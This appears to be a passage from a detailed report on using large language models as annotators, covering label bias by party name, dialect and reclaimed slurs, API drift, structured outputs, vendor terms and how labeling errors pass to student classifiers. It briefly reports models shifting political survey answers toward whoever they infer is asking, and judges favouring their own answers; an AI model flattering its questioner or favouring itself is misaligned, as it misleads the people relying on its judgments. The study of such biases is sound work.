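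Kotte tried three changes to the prompt: adding language about safety and fairness, describing the model as a labeling function instead of an assistant, and allowing brief reasoning before the label. None of these changes worked for all three models. Reasoning cut the share of hateful tweets that Zephyr missed from 31.6 to 20.2 percent, but slightly raised it for Mistral and Qwen. It also cut the share of all tweets that Mistral labeled as hate speech from 75.2 to 65.0 percent, but the correct share was 43.0 percent.

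In its original labels, Zephyr marked 43.0 percent of the 500 tweets as hateful, which is exactly the true share (215 tweets). However, it missed 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 others. These errors cancel out in an estimate of how common hate speech is, but a student model trained on the labels would learn from 136 wrong ones.

#### Reclaimed slurs

A slur can be harmless when members of the group it targets use it among themselves, with pride or affection. Linguists call this reclaiming the slur. Chance and Chang had at least five people per post, all from the communities concerned, label 300 posts containing one of three slurs. They compared these labels with those of GPT-4o, three older open-weight chatbots and four moderation systems.

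Agreement was poor. Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 means chance-level agreement, ranged from -0.10 to 0.30 across the systems. On posts with the n-word, kappa was negative for nearly all the systems. About 59 percent of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59 percent of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only when the prompt included definitions.

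Definitions improved the F1 scores of four systems and lowered those of two. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved most, from 0.45 to 0.64, after the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. This difference may have helped the model a little to tell the two uses apart, although Chance and Chang call the drop uniform and say it did not help.

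The comparison with people is also not quite fair. The human annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the paper does not mention this assumption when it describes the models' task. If the prompts left it out, some of the disagreement comes from the missing information. A news site has the same problem, because it often doesn't know who wrote a comment.

### Party names and political topics

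The best evidence that a name can change a label comes from a paired test in *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025). The researchers had models label 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral toward immigration. Each statement appeared in five versions, one without a party name and four with one, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." Each model labeled every version ten times, and the researchers kept the most frequent label.

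The table shows how a party name changed the labels on average, compared with the version without one.

| Party name | Positive labels (percentage points) | Negative labels (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | -10.9 |
| Social Democrats (center-left) | +6.7 | -5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | -15.9 | +17.2 |

The center-right People's Party had a smaller effect, toward negative labels. Party names probably affect the labels because the training text often mentions each party together with its position on immigration, so the models can infer an answer from the name when the statement is vague. In a second test, on 200 statements about mostly less divisive issues, party names had no consistent effect. This supports the explanation and counts against the idea that the models simply favor some parties.

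Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect, and the names of the two left-leaning parties produced even more positive labels than without the instruction. Asking the models to answer as an average citizen, or as a citizen with little information, had the same result.

Whether the effect is an error depends on the codebook. A sentence such as "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" is ambiguous, and knowing the party helps a reader interpret it. Using the party's name may therefore improve the label if the researcher wants to know what the party meant. But it biases a comparison of how parties write about immigration, because part of the measured difference then comes from the annotator's expectations.

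Vallejo Vera and Driggers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, all of which have been replaced by newer models. Other names have similar effects. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) cites two experiments from 2025. In one, models agreed less with one another about a statement when its source was named. In the other, the name of a news outlet shifted the models' ratings of an unchanged article toward the outlet's known political leaning.

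#### Political skew without names

Political labels can also be skewed when the text names no party. Kotte's three models labeled 280 tweets as against abortion, in favor of it, or "none". In the gold labels, 67.5 percent of the tweets were against, but Zephyr labeled only 27.9 percent that way, and Mistral and Qwen 43.9 percent each. The models labeled many of the others "none", one of the two rare classes in this dataset. Adding the safety language lowered Mistral's figure to 37.1 percent. The best result, from Mistral with reasoning, was still 13.6 points below the gold share.

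Kotte calls this neutrality bias and suggests that the models avoid strong positions. The models may instead avoid labeling people specifically as opponents of abortion. Because most of the tweets were against abortion, both explanations predict similar results. Testing the models on tweets that mostly favored abortion rights would distinguish between the explanations.

*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found a smaller skew in news about elections and campaigns. Sentiment toward the topic had a small but significant effect on the ideology that zero-shot GPT and Llama models assigned to an article (0.034 and 0.056). The effect was not significant in human labels (0.016) or in those of a GPT model fine-tuned on human labels (0.009). On strongly partisan topics, the effect had the same direction in human and model labels.

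Two models can also skew labels differently. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used labels from several LLMs to repeat a study of how Russian news attributes good and bad economic news to Russian officials. The models interpreted the task so differently that their labels supported opposite conclusions.

A questionnaire about the chatbot's own political views is unlikely to predict such errors. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), every model's answers moved toward the Democrats or the Republicans depending on who the prompt said was asking. These were survey answers rather than labels, but they suggest that such questionnaires partly measure how a model adapts to the person asking.

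### Dialect

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) ran a paired test on dialect with 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Törnberg wrote 15 short introductions and 20 messages in Standard American English. He made a second version of each in African American English by applying nine grammatical features, such as "ain't" and multiple negation, while keeping the content the same. The models answered yes-or-no questions about the text or its writer.

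| Question | Average change in "yes" answers with African American English (percentage points) | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | -77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | -68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable? | -30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

The two largest changes are the hardest to interpret. Many people use "professional tone" to mean standard English, so a codebook would have to specify whether dialect counts. The changes for anger and toxicity are smaller but more clearly errors, because the two versions make the same complaint in the same situation. Törnberg attributes the changes to training text in which people look down on the dialect.

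Some features of the test may have enlarged the differences. All 20 messages expressed confrontation or frustration, so many were probably close to the boundary between toxic and harmless. Each request contained ten texts from both dialects, which may have made the contrast more noticeable. Text produced by following a list of rules may also use more dialect features than a real comment.

Törnberg also tested names, using short texts such as "Hi, I'm {NAME}. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." These effects were much smaller. Eighteen models rated texts with Black names as more aggressive than the same texts with white names, but the average difference was 1.2 percentage points, and it was significant in only one model. The largest average difference was in hiring, where the models rated people with Arab names as hireable 7.6 points more often than people with white names.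 Human hiring studies usually find the opposite, and the models perhaps differ because developers had trained them to avoid the familiar hiring bias.

The tests ran between January and March 2026, and the leading models have changed since then. But all 19 models had much the same dialect bias, so a developer shouldn't assume that a newer one is free of it. Törnberg did not test whether a different prompt would reduce the bias. A small gold sample may not reveal the bias, because it may contain only a few comments in the dialect.

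### Languages with less training data

LLMs learn from much more English text than Bangla text, although Bangla has more than 200 million speakers. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) had 17 models sort 5,000 Bangla comments into five kinds of hateful content or "not hateful". The models did poorly. GPT-4o mini had an F1 score of 42.4 percent when the prompt gave it the identity of a politician. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, scored about the same, and the researchers conclude that larger models are not reliably better. Newer models have since replaced those they tested.

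The study did not include the same comments in English, so these scores don't measure a language gap. The categories also overlap. One comment called for a man to be beaten with shoes, and its gold label was "violence", but the options "harassment", "offensive" and "harmful" would also fit. So models might also score badly on an English dataset with these labels.

In the paired part of the study, the researchers kept the comment fixed and changed only the identity that the prompt gave the annotator, for example from male to female. They counted a changed label as annotator bias. This is a reasonable test of whether a persona affects the labels, but it doesn't show how the models treat Bangla.

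To measure a language gap, researchers would need the same comments in both languages, one codebook, and native speakers to check that each insult is still an insult after translation. The prompt's language may also matter. *Guardians of Discourse* (2024) found that models understood a text better when the prompt was in the same language, but that adding translations did not improve performance.

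### Length, position and style in ratings

When the annotator chooses the better of two answers, features unrelated to quality can affect its choice. *Fact or Fiction?* (2024) cites earlier research that LLM judges often favor their own answers and are sensitive to the order and length of the answers. That research used models that have since been replaced, so a developer should test the current annotator for each of the three preferences separately.

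To test for position bias, the developer shows the annotator the same two answers in both orders and counts how often the first answer shown wins. Random guessing gives 50 percent over both orders together, and a higher figure shows a preference for the first position. Counting how often the choice changes with the order isn't enough, because an annotator that guessed at random would change half of its choices, about as many as GPT-4 did in Liu and colleagues' test. Keeping only the choices that agree in both orders removes most of this error, but it requires twice as many judgments and discards the closest comparisons.

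A bias toward longer answers is harder to test for because a longer answer may contain more information. The developer can add sentences that only repeat what the answer says and check whether the annotator rates the answer higher. If the annotator learned this bias from people who rated longer answers higher, an instruction to ignore length may fail, as the instruction to ignore party names did.

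A preference for its own answers doesn't prove bias either, because the annotator's answers may be better. A fair test compares its choices with those of careful human raters on the same pairs:

self-preference = share of its own answers that the annotator prefers − share that people prefer.

The developer can separate self-preference from LLM judges' general preference for machine-written text by having the annotator compare its own answers with another chatbot's, rather than with human writing. The developer can then test whether the annotator is reacting to style by rewriting one answer in a different style without changing its content.

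### Human annotators have similar biases

Human labels contain many of the same errors. Vallejo Vera and Driggers borrowed their design from a 2018 experiment in which ten people labeled the same Austrian statements. The Greens' name made the labels more positive, the Freedom Party's name made them more negative, and the two centrist parties' names had no effect.

Dialect also affects the labels that human annotators give. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes two studies by Sap and colleagues. In 2019, they found that features of African American English were linked with toxicity in widely used hate-speech datasets. Telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect made them significantly less likely to call it offensive, so changing the instructions reduced this error. In 2022, they found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely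 to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Chatbots can have biases and still be no worse than human annotators overall. *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (2025) reports that LLMs did better than experts at labeling political messages on social media.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that models rely on party names more than people do, but the size of the difference depends on the calculation. In the 2024 version of their paper, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 22 percentage points for people and about 46 for the models. Those figures adjust for differences between the statements. The 13.9-point figure in the table above does not, and the paper gives no matching figure for people.

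When GPT-4o had labeled a statement neutral, adding the Social Democrats' name changed the label to positive in 18 percent of cases and never to negative. People's neutral labels changed in both directions about equally often, so much of the human variation was random error, while GPT-4o's changes were systematic. Errors in a training set partly cancel out only if they go in both directions. A team of annotators may also include people with different biases, whereas one chatbot applies the same bias to all 50,000 comments. But a bias that the whole team shares won't cancel out either, and many annotators seem to share one about dialect.

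In a fair comparison, people and the chatbot label the same texts with the same codebook and the same information about the author. The result also depends on which people take part. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students and one trained linguist label how speakers in TED talks express feelings and judgments. The students did not agree well with one another, and the models' labels matched the linguist's better than the students'. A study that used only the students would have made the models look worse. But the standard was one person's reading, so the study can't show whether the linguist and the models shared a bias.

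A paired test partly avoids this problem because people only have to decide whether the changed feature should affect the label, not which label is correct. The news site could show each version of the budget comment to a different group of ten readers, since anyone who saw both would guess the purpose. It would need many such pairs, and would have to measure how much two groups of readers disagree about identical comments. If the party name changes the readers' labels by no more than this disagreement but consistently changes the chatbot's, the chatbot has the larger bias.

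## What changes when the annotator is a closed commercial model

A paired test, such as the one with two party names, works only if the annotator stays the same from one request to the next. A developer who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can make sure of this. A closed model runs on the vendor's servers, and the developer can check it only through its outputs.

### What the user can see and control

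Vendors of closed models keep the weights private and rarely disclose the training data, so a developer can't rule out that the model has already seen the test comments. Organizations that release open-weight models rarely disclose the training data either. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) names only one notable exception, the OLMo models from the research institute AI2.

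How much else the developer controls depends on how they reach the model.

| Access | Who writes the instructions? | Can the model change without notice? | Can the vendor withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Vendor and user | Yes | Yes |
| API, undated name | Mostly the user | Yes | Yes |
| API, dated version | Mostly the user | The version should stay fixed, but the servers can change | Yes |
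| Open weights on the user's own machine | User | No | No |

In a chat window, the vendor adds a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, the chatbot on X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A change like that could alter which texts the model labels ABUSIVE or NOT_ABUSIVE, even if the annotation prompt stays the same.

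Through an API, the developer writes the system prompt and chooses a model by name. A dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, should always select the same version, while OpenAI's names that contain "latest" switch to newer versions without notice. Contract terms are another reason to use the API instead of the chat window. OpenAI's *Education terms*, for example, forbid users to extract output automatically, so a script that pasted 50,000 comments into the chat window would violate those terms.

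Vendors eventually retire even model versions identified by date. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, point out that this can happen before a study that used the model gets through peer review. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025, brought it back, and removed it again in 2026.

### How often models change

In the best-known study of drift, a change in a model's behavior over time, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks and found large differences. The versions were explicitly different ones, as Chauvin and colleagues note. The study is therefore better evidence that an update can change a model's answers than that a fixed version drifts, though writers on annotation sometimes cite it as evidence of unannounced change.

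Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, repeatedly asked OpenAI models over 18 months to predict an electronic property of a material from its chemical formula. GPT-4's error stayed within 9 percent of its average, and GPT-3.5's within 19 percent. GPT-4o's error differed from its average by up to 43 percent, which the researchers attribute to a change on November 20, 2024 in the model served under that name. The smaller variations may partly reflect randomness. The models were also predicting numbers, and a shift in a predicted number does not necessarily correspond to a changed label.

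Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each an address where one company serves one model. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of possible first tokens in the reply. These probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged only jumps far outside the endpoint's usual variation.

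They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models served by hosting companies. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had none, although about six would have been expected at the average rate. Microsoft's Azure, which serves some of the same models, had two changes across four endpoints, at least one of them on GPT-4o. No company confirmed a specific change. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show how many labels would differ.

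A later study detected changes from the replies alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. The reason this works also explains which labels drift first. Let d be the annotator's internal score for ABUSIVE minus its score for NOT_ABUSIVE, and T the temperature. If no other reply is possible,

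P(ABUSIVE) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/T)).

With d = 0.1 and T = 1, the annotator answers ABUSIVE about 52 percent of the time. If a small update changes d to −0.1, the rate falls to 48 percent, a difference that would take more than a thousand requests to detect. At T = 0.01, the same update changes the answer from almost always ABUSIVE to almost always NOT_ABUSIVE. For a comment with d = 3, an update of this size has almost no effect on the answers at either temperature.

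The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days in this way and found lasting changes on eight. One hosting company's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion parameters. An open-weight model is therefore a stable annotator only if the developer controls the copy used for labeling.

A model can also malfunction while its version stays the same. The same paper describes bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's replies in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At the worst point, they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

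Drift matters when labeling takes months or when the developer adds new comments to an old training set, though it can't change labels already saved. If the annotator flags 25 percent of comments in January and 20 percent of similar ones in June, the student learns from two different boundaries. The news site could detect this cheaply by resending the same few dozen borderline comments every week. If their labels shift, it should rerun the gold-labeled comments to check whether accuracy has changed too.

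### Repeating the same request

Even without drift, identical requests can get different labels. At high temperatures, most of this variation is deliberate, because the model samples each token from a probability distribution. At temperature zero, it should choose the most probable token, but some variation remains. Servers process many users' requests together, and the batch size slightly affects how the arithmetic is rounded. When two labels are nearly tied, these rounding differences can change which one the model outputs. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also lists numerical precision and hardware as causes.

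The measured variation is often small:

- Google's closed Gemini Flash rated emotion on a scale from 1 to 9 in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025). Repeated ratings had an average standard deviation below 0.2 points.
- An open-weight Llama model, reached through an API, labeled 1,000 texts twice for *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025). Krippendorff's alpha between the two rounds was 0.99.
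- Google's open-weight Gemma 4 had F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 in three runs on political advertisements, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report.

The Gemma scores are very stable but not very good, and similar scores can still conceal changed labels.

Open weights alone don't guarantee repeatable labels. Nakamura and colleagues labeled 1,400 texts ten times with each of seven open-weight models at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B changed labels most often, while the Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models were much more stable. For three of the seven models, labels changed significantly more often on texts the human coders disagreed on.

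Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) repeated labeling tasks over several months. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera report that the closed models' results varied more than those of crowd workers, while those of a locally installed Llama model varied less. They object that the study compared several models with a single pool of workers, and that several pools might have varied more. This objection weakens the comparison with crowd workers but does not affect the local model's advantage over the closed models.

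A developer can make an open-weight model fully repeatable by always taking the most probable token and fixing the hardware, software and batch size. For closed models, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose a looser standard, which is to run the task several times, report the average and the spread, and count a replication as successful if it falls within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations. A developer who needs only one training set can just save every reply with its prompt, settings, model version and date.

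### Prefilled replies and structured output

A labeling script can also stop working when the vendor changes its product. Some scripts used prefilled replies, in which the developer writes the beginning of the chatbot's answer, such as "Label:", and the model continues it. This made the model much more likely to give a label than a greeting or an explanation. Anthropic dropped support for prefilled replies in Claude 4.6 and later models, which return an error when a request includes one.

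A change in how a model reasons is harder to notice than an error, because the script still gets valid labels. Most of Anthropic's newest models skip reasoning on easy requests, but Claude Fable 5.2 reasons before almost every reply when the developer sets its effort to high or above. Since reasoning can change the labels, a developer who moves to such a model should check the labels again even if the prompt stays the same.

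The replacement for prefilling is structured output. The developer sends a schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted reply:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "label": {"type": "string", "enum": ["ABUSIVE", "NOT_ABUSIVE"]}
  },
  "required": ["label"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The vendor's software turns the schema into a grammar, and at each step the model can choose only tokens that the grammar allows. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, this guarantees a valid reply in most cases, with some exceptions and side effects:

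- **Refusals.** The model can still refuse, and a refusal need not match the schema. If it refuses the most violent comments and the developer drops them, the student will have no examples of the worst abuse.
- **Cut-off replies.** A reply that reaches the length limit may be incomplete.
- **Capital letters.** The model may capitalize a label differently from the schema, so the parser should ignore capitalization.
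- **Order of fields.** Required fields come before optional ones. If the label is required and an explanation is optional, the label comes first and can't draw on the explanation.
- **Extra instructions.** The vendor adds a system prompt that describes the format, so switching the feature on also changes the prompt.

A reply that fits the schema above can still be wrong, because the model must choose one of two labels even when a comment is empty or in a language it can't read. A third label, such as UNCLEAR, gives the model an alternative to guessing.

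### Permission to train on the labels

The major vendors restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, which affects some student models more than others. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* forbids customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, "except for a Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) exempted models that mainly categorize, classify or organize data, as long as the customer did not distribute them or offer them commercially to third parties. "Permitted Exception" probably refers to something similar, but developers should check the definition in their own contract.

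Anthropic's *Commercial terms* forbid customers from using the service to build competing products, including training competing AI models. Google's terms for the Gemini API also forbid using it to develop competing models.

An abuse filter that the news site uses only on its own comments fits OpenAI's 2023 exception and hardly competes with a chatbot. If the site sells the filter to other publishers, the exception no longer applies, and the filter might compete with OpenAI's own moderation system. The article summarizer is a less clear case because it is not a classifier and chatbots also summarize. A general chatbot trained on another chatbot's answers most clearly competes. Vendors revise their terms, so the developer should save the version in force on the day of labeling.

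The main public disputes have been about general models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used its models' outputs for distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts.

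### Choosing between closed and open annotators

Cheng and colleagues compared four closed and three open-weight models on nine tasks. The table gives the best Cohen's kappa in each group, measured against human labels.

| Task | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Type of business proposal | 0.605 | 0.566 |
| Attributes in product reviews | 0.554 | 0.501 |
| Intent in customer service dialogs | 0.427 | 0.251 |
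| Breakdowns in customer service dialogs | 0.727 | 0.744 |
| Sense of connectedness (present or not) | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Type of connectedness | 0.371 | 0.338 |
| Toxic language | 0.471 | 0.389 |
| Criticism of academic papers | 0.570 | 0.580 |
| Sentiment | 0.918 | 0.935 |

The closed models led on six tasks, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 led on three. Cheng and colleagues conclude that on every task where a closed model led, at least one open-weight model showed no statistically detectable difference in performance from the leader.

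This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The human-labeled samples for the main tasks had only 200 to 300 texts, so the test could miss differences that would matter in a large training set. The test also compared the share of exactly correct answers rather than kappa, and kappa shows a wide gap on customer intent. The published comparison covers five of the six tasks that closed models won, but it leaves out toxic language, the task closest to the news site's. Newer models have replaced those in the table, so a developer should run current ones on the gold-labeled comments.

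Price hardly matters for a job this small. At the rate Pipal and colleagues paid, 50,000 labels would cost about $8, and Anthropic halves its prices for requests sent in batches. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera estimate that renting a suitable graphics processor costs $0.50 to $1.50 an hour, and using a university's own machine may cost nothing extra. But setting up an open-weight model takes skilled time, which can cost more than the labels or the hardware. A larger open-weight model does not always cost more to run. McLaren and colleagues found that Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters used fewer resources than the smallest models they tested from other families.

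A closed model is a reasonable choice when it does clearly better on the gold-labeled comments, its terms permit training on its labels, and the developer needs the labels only once. An open-weight model on the developer's own machine is better for confidential texts, for labeling that continues for years, and for research that others must be able to repeat. With an open-weight model, the developer can also more easily find out whether the annotator and student share a base model, which matters because hidden traits can pass between models that do. A developer who chooses a closed annotator should still label a sample with an open-weight backup, because once the closed model is retired, the developer can no longer run both on new texts.

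## How labeling errors reach the trained model

The news site now has 50,000 labeled comments, some with wrong labels. A student trained on them can be more accurate than its training labels, because it can smooth out mistakes that follow no pattern. It can also learn a recurring mistake as if it were part of the task.

### Two parts of the student's error

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, divide the student's expected error into two parts. For any comment, let P be the true probabilities of the labels, P_S the annotator's probabilities, and P̂ the student's. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

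KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all labels y of P(y) × log[P(y) ÷ Q(y)].

It is zero when P and Q are identical, and it becomes large when Q gives little probability to a label that is very likely under P. Averaged over comments, the student's expected error is roughly

E[KL(P ‖ P̂)] ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)],

where E stands for the average over all the training sets that the annotator might have produced.

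KL(P ‖ P_S) is the annotation error, the distance between the annotator's labels and the truth. It depends on neither the student nor the number of comments. E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)] is the training error, the distance between the student and its annotator. It shrinks as the training set grows, because the student gets more examples of the annotator's labels. The student is trained to match those labels, so with unlimited data it ends up at P_S and not at P. Labeling 500,000 comments instead of 50,000 therefore produces a better copy of the annotator, including its systematic errors.

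The approximation is inaccurate for students that improve on their annotator. Lu and Smith adapted the formula from an exact 1998 result by Tom Heskes, replacing a kind of average of the trained students with P_S. Their version therefore assumes that students match the annotator on average. If a student somehow learned P perfectly, its error would be zero, but the formula would still give a positive number.

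### A reclaimed word in 10,000 comments

Suppose 400 of 10,000 comments use a reclaimed word harmlessly, and one annotator marks all 400 as abusive. It also mislabels 3 percent of the other 9,600 comments at random, which makes 288 errors. It gets 688 labels wrong in total, so its accuracy is 93.1 percent. A second annotator also makes 688 errors, but spreads them randomly over all 10,000 comments.

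| | Annotator with the reclaimed-word error | Annotator with random errors only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on the 400 comments with the word | 400 | about 28 |
| Wrong labels on the other 9,600 | 288 | about 660 |
| Annotator's accuracy | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Ideal student's accuracy on similar new comments | 96% | close to 100% |
| Ideal student's accuracy on harmless uses of the word | 0% | close to 100% |

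A capable student model averages out the random errors. If 97 of 100 similar comments have the right label, the best prediction for all of them is that label. The student can't average out the 400 errors, because every harmless use of the word has the same wrong label.

The annotation error reflects this difference. If each comment has one correct label, the divergence is −log 0.97, or about 0.03, when the annotator gives that label a probability of 97 percent, and −log 0.01, or about 4.6, when it gives that label only 1 percent. In total, the 400 comments contribute about six times as much to the annotation error as the other 9,600.

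The example depends on several assumptions:

- The student is able to learn the correct boundary, and the training set has enough similar comments to outvote each random error.
- Training stops before the student memorizes individual wrong labels.
- The random errors really are unrelated to the text, and no recognizable kind of comment has more wrong labels than right ones because of them.
- The student can recognize the word, and the training set contains no correctly labeled harmless uses of it.
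- New comments have the same mix of topics and language as the old ones.

Real students fall short of these ideal figures. The pattern can also change abruptly with the annotator's error rate, because training can turn a partial bias into a complete one or remove it. If the annotator marked 60 percent of the harmless uses as abusive, and nothing in the text distinguished those from the rest, a student that always picked the more probable label would mark all the harmless uses as abusive. If the annotator marked 40 percent, the student would mark none.

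Testing each student on held-out labels from its own annotator is misleading because it favors the biased student. The student that learned the reclaimed-word error agrees with its annotator on 97.1 percent of the comments, because they differ only on the 288 random errors. The nearly perfect student agrees with its annotator on 93.1 percent.

### Students of small annotators

Lu and Smith measured the loss in practice by training RoBERTa on gold labels and on labels from two open-weight Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompts contained three worked examples, so the results are few-shot, and newer models have since replaced these small annotators. Each training set had at most 5,000 texts. The tasks were judging film reviews, sorting products into four categories, deciding whether a manifesto sentence concerns the past, present or future, and classifying tweets as hate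 speech, merely offensive or harmless.

| Task (student's accuracy / macro-F1, percent) | Gold labels | Labels from the 3B model | Labels from the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 / 93.8 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 93.0 / 92.9 |
| Products | 96.3 / 96.2 | 66.1 / 66.6 | 92.7 / 92.9 |
| Manifestos | 83.6 / 79.4 | 66.0 / 41.9 | 71.5 / 60.6 |
| Tweets | 91.1 / 75.2 | 86.9 / 65.2 | 83.9 / 56.5 |

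Classifying the film reviews is an easy task with two equally common labels, and the annotators' labels worked almost as well as gold ones. On the two unbalanced datasets, much of the damage doesn't show up in accuracy. With labels from the 7B model, the tweet classifier lost 7 points of accuracy but 19 points of macro-F1. Lu and Smith examined the errors by hand and found that both the annotator and the classifier trained on its labels did poorly on the rare classes.

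They interpret this as a mild form of model collapse, the loss of rare content when models train on the output of earlier models. That process usually takes several generations, and here there was only one. The result would be explained just as well if the students simply copied the annotator's mistakes. The paper does not report how accurate the Qwen labels were, so readers can't tell whether the students were less accurate than their annotators or about the same.

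The setup may also have contributed to the 30-point drop on products. The instruction in the prompt was to answer with the name of a label, but the software allowed only a number, and a small model may handle that conflict badly.

#### Unstable predictions

Lu and Smith trained each student five times and compared the five versions on the same test texts. With gold labels, all five versions gave the same answer for 82 percent of the manifesto sentences, and Krippendorff's alpha among them was 0.84. These figures were 50 percent and 0.53 with labels from the 3B model, and 30 percent and 0.44 with labels from the 7B model. If the news site's filter were this unstable, retraining it on the same comments could change which ones it hides, even if its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

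The paper concludes that a larger annotator does not make the students more stable, but its figures are mixed. Alpha fell with the larger annotator on manifestos and film reviews, but rose from 0.75 to 0.79 on products and from 0.57 to 0.68 on tweets. The paper also reports exactly the same accuracy on the manifestos for all five students of the 3B model, which looks doubtful because they disagreed on half of the sentences and their macro-F1 scores varied.

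The KL formula does not predict this instability. Lu and Smith suggest that small fluctuations in the labels do more harm where the annotator is far from the truth, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation. A simpler possibility is that inconsistent labels leave the student model with nearly tied predictions on many texts, so small random variation in training determines which label it outputs.

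#### An early plateau

Models trained on the Qwen models' labels also stopped improving sooner than those trained on gold labels as the training set grew. The formula does predict this, because annotation error sets a minimum error rate that more labels can't lower. In the reclaimed-word example, that minimum is 4 percent, whether the site labels 10,000 comments or a million.

Lu and Smith's own curves end at 5,000 texts, and for larger training sets they reproduce a plot from an earlier study. A flat curve also isn't enough to establish why it is flat. Random labeling errors slow a student model's improvement without putting a lower limit on its error, and slow improvement can look like no improvement over a short range of training set sizes.

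### Students of GPT-4

GPT-4, a stronger annotator, gave much better results in a study by Pangakis and Wolken (2024), *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*. They used it to label 1,000 texts for each of 14 classification tasks from recent social science articles. The human labels came from password-protected archives, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen them in training. Pangakis and Wolken call their prompts few-shot but describe them as the original studies' coding instructions, so it is unclear whether the prompts contained worked examples. They also revised each prompt after comparing GPT-4's labels with human ones on 250 texts.

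They then trained three small models on either GPT-4's labels or human labels and tested them on 1,000 human-labeled texts per task. The table gives the median F1 score across the 14 tasks. GPT-4's own median was 0.59.

| Training labels | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 human labels | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 human labels | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

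The paper's summary reports a performance gap of 0.039 between students trained on GPT-4 labels and those trained on human labels, and of 0.006 between the GPT-4-trained students and GPT-4 itself. Both figures match the results for BERT, which lost the least performance. The gap between students trained on GPT-4 and human labels was about 0.10 for DistilBERT and 0.13 for RoBERTa. Still, all three students performed better with 1,000 GPT-4 labels than with 250 human labels. This is useful in practice because Pangakis and Wolken estimate that 1,000 labels cost $187 with trained assistants and $15 with GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced.

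Models with similar F1 scores can make very different mistakes. BERT trained on human labels had a median precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.54. BERT trained on GPT-4's labels reproduced GPT-4's tendency to label too many items positive, with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.74, close to GPT-4's own 0.51 and 0.80.

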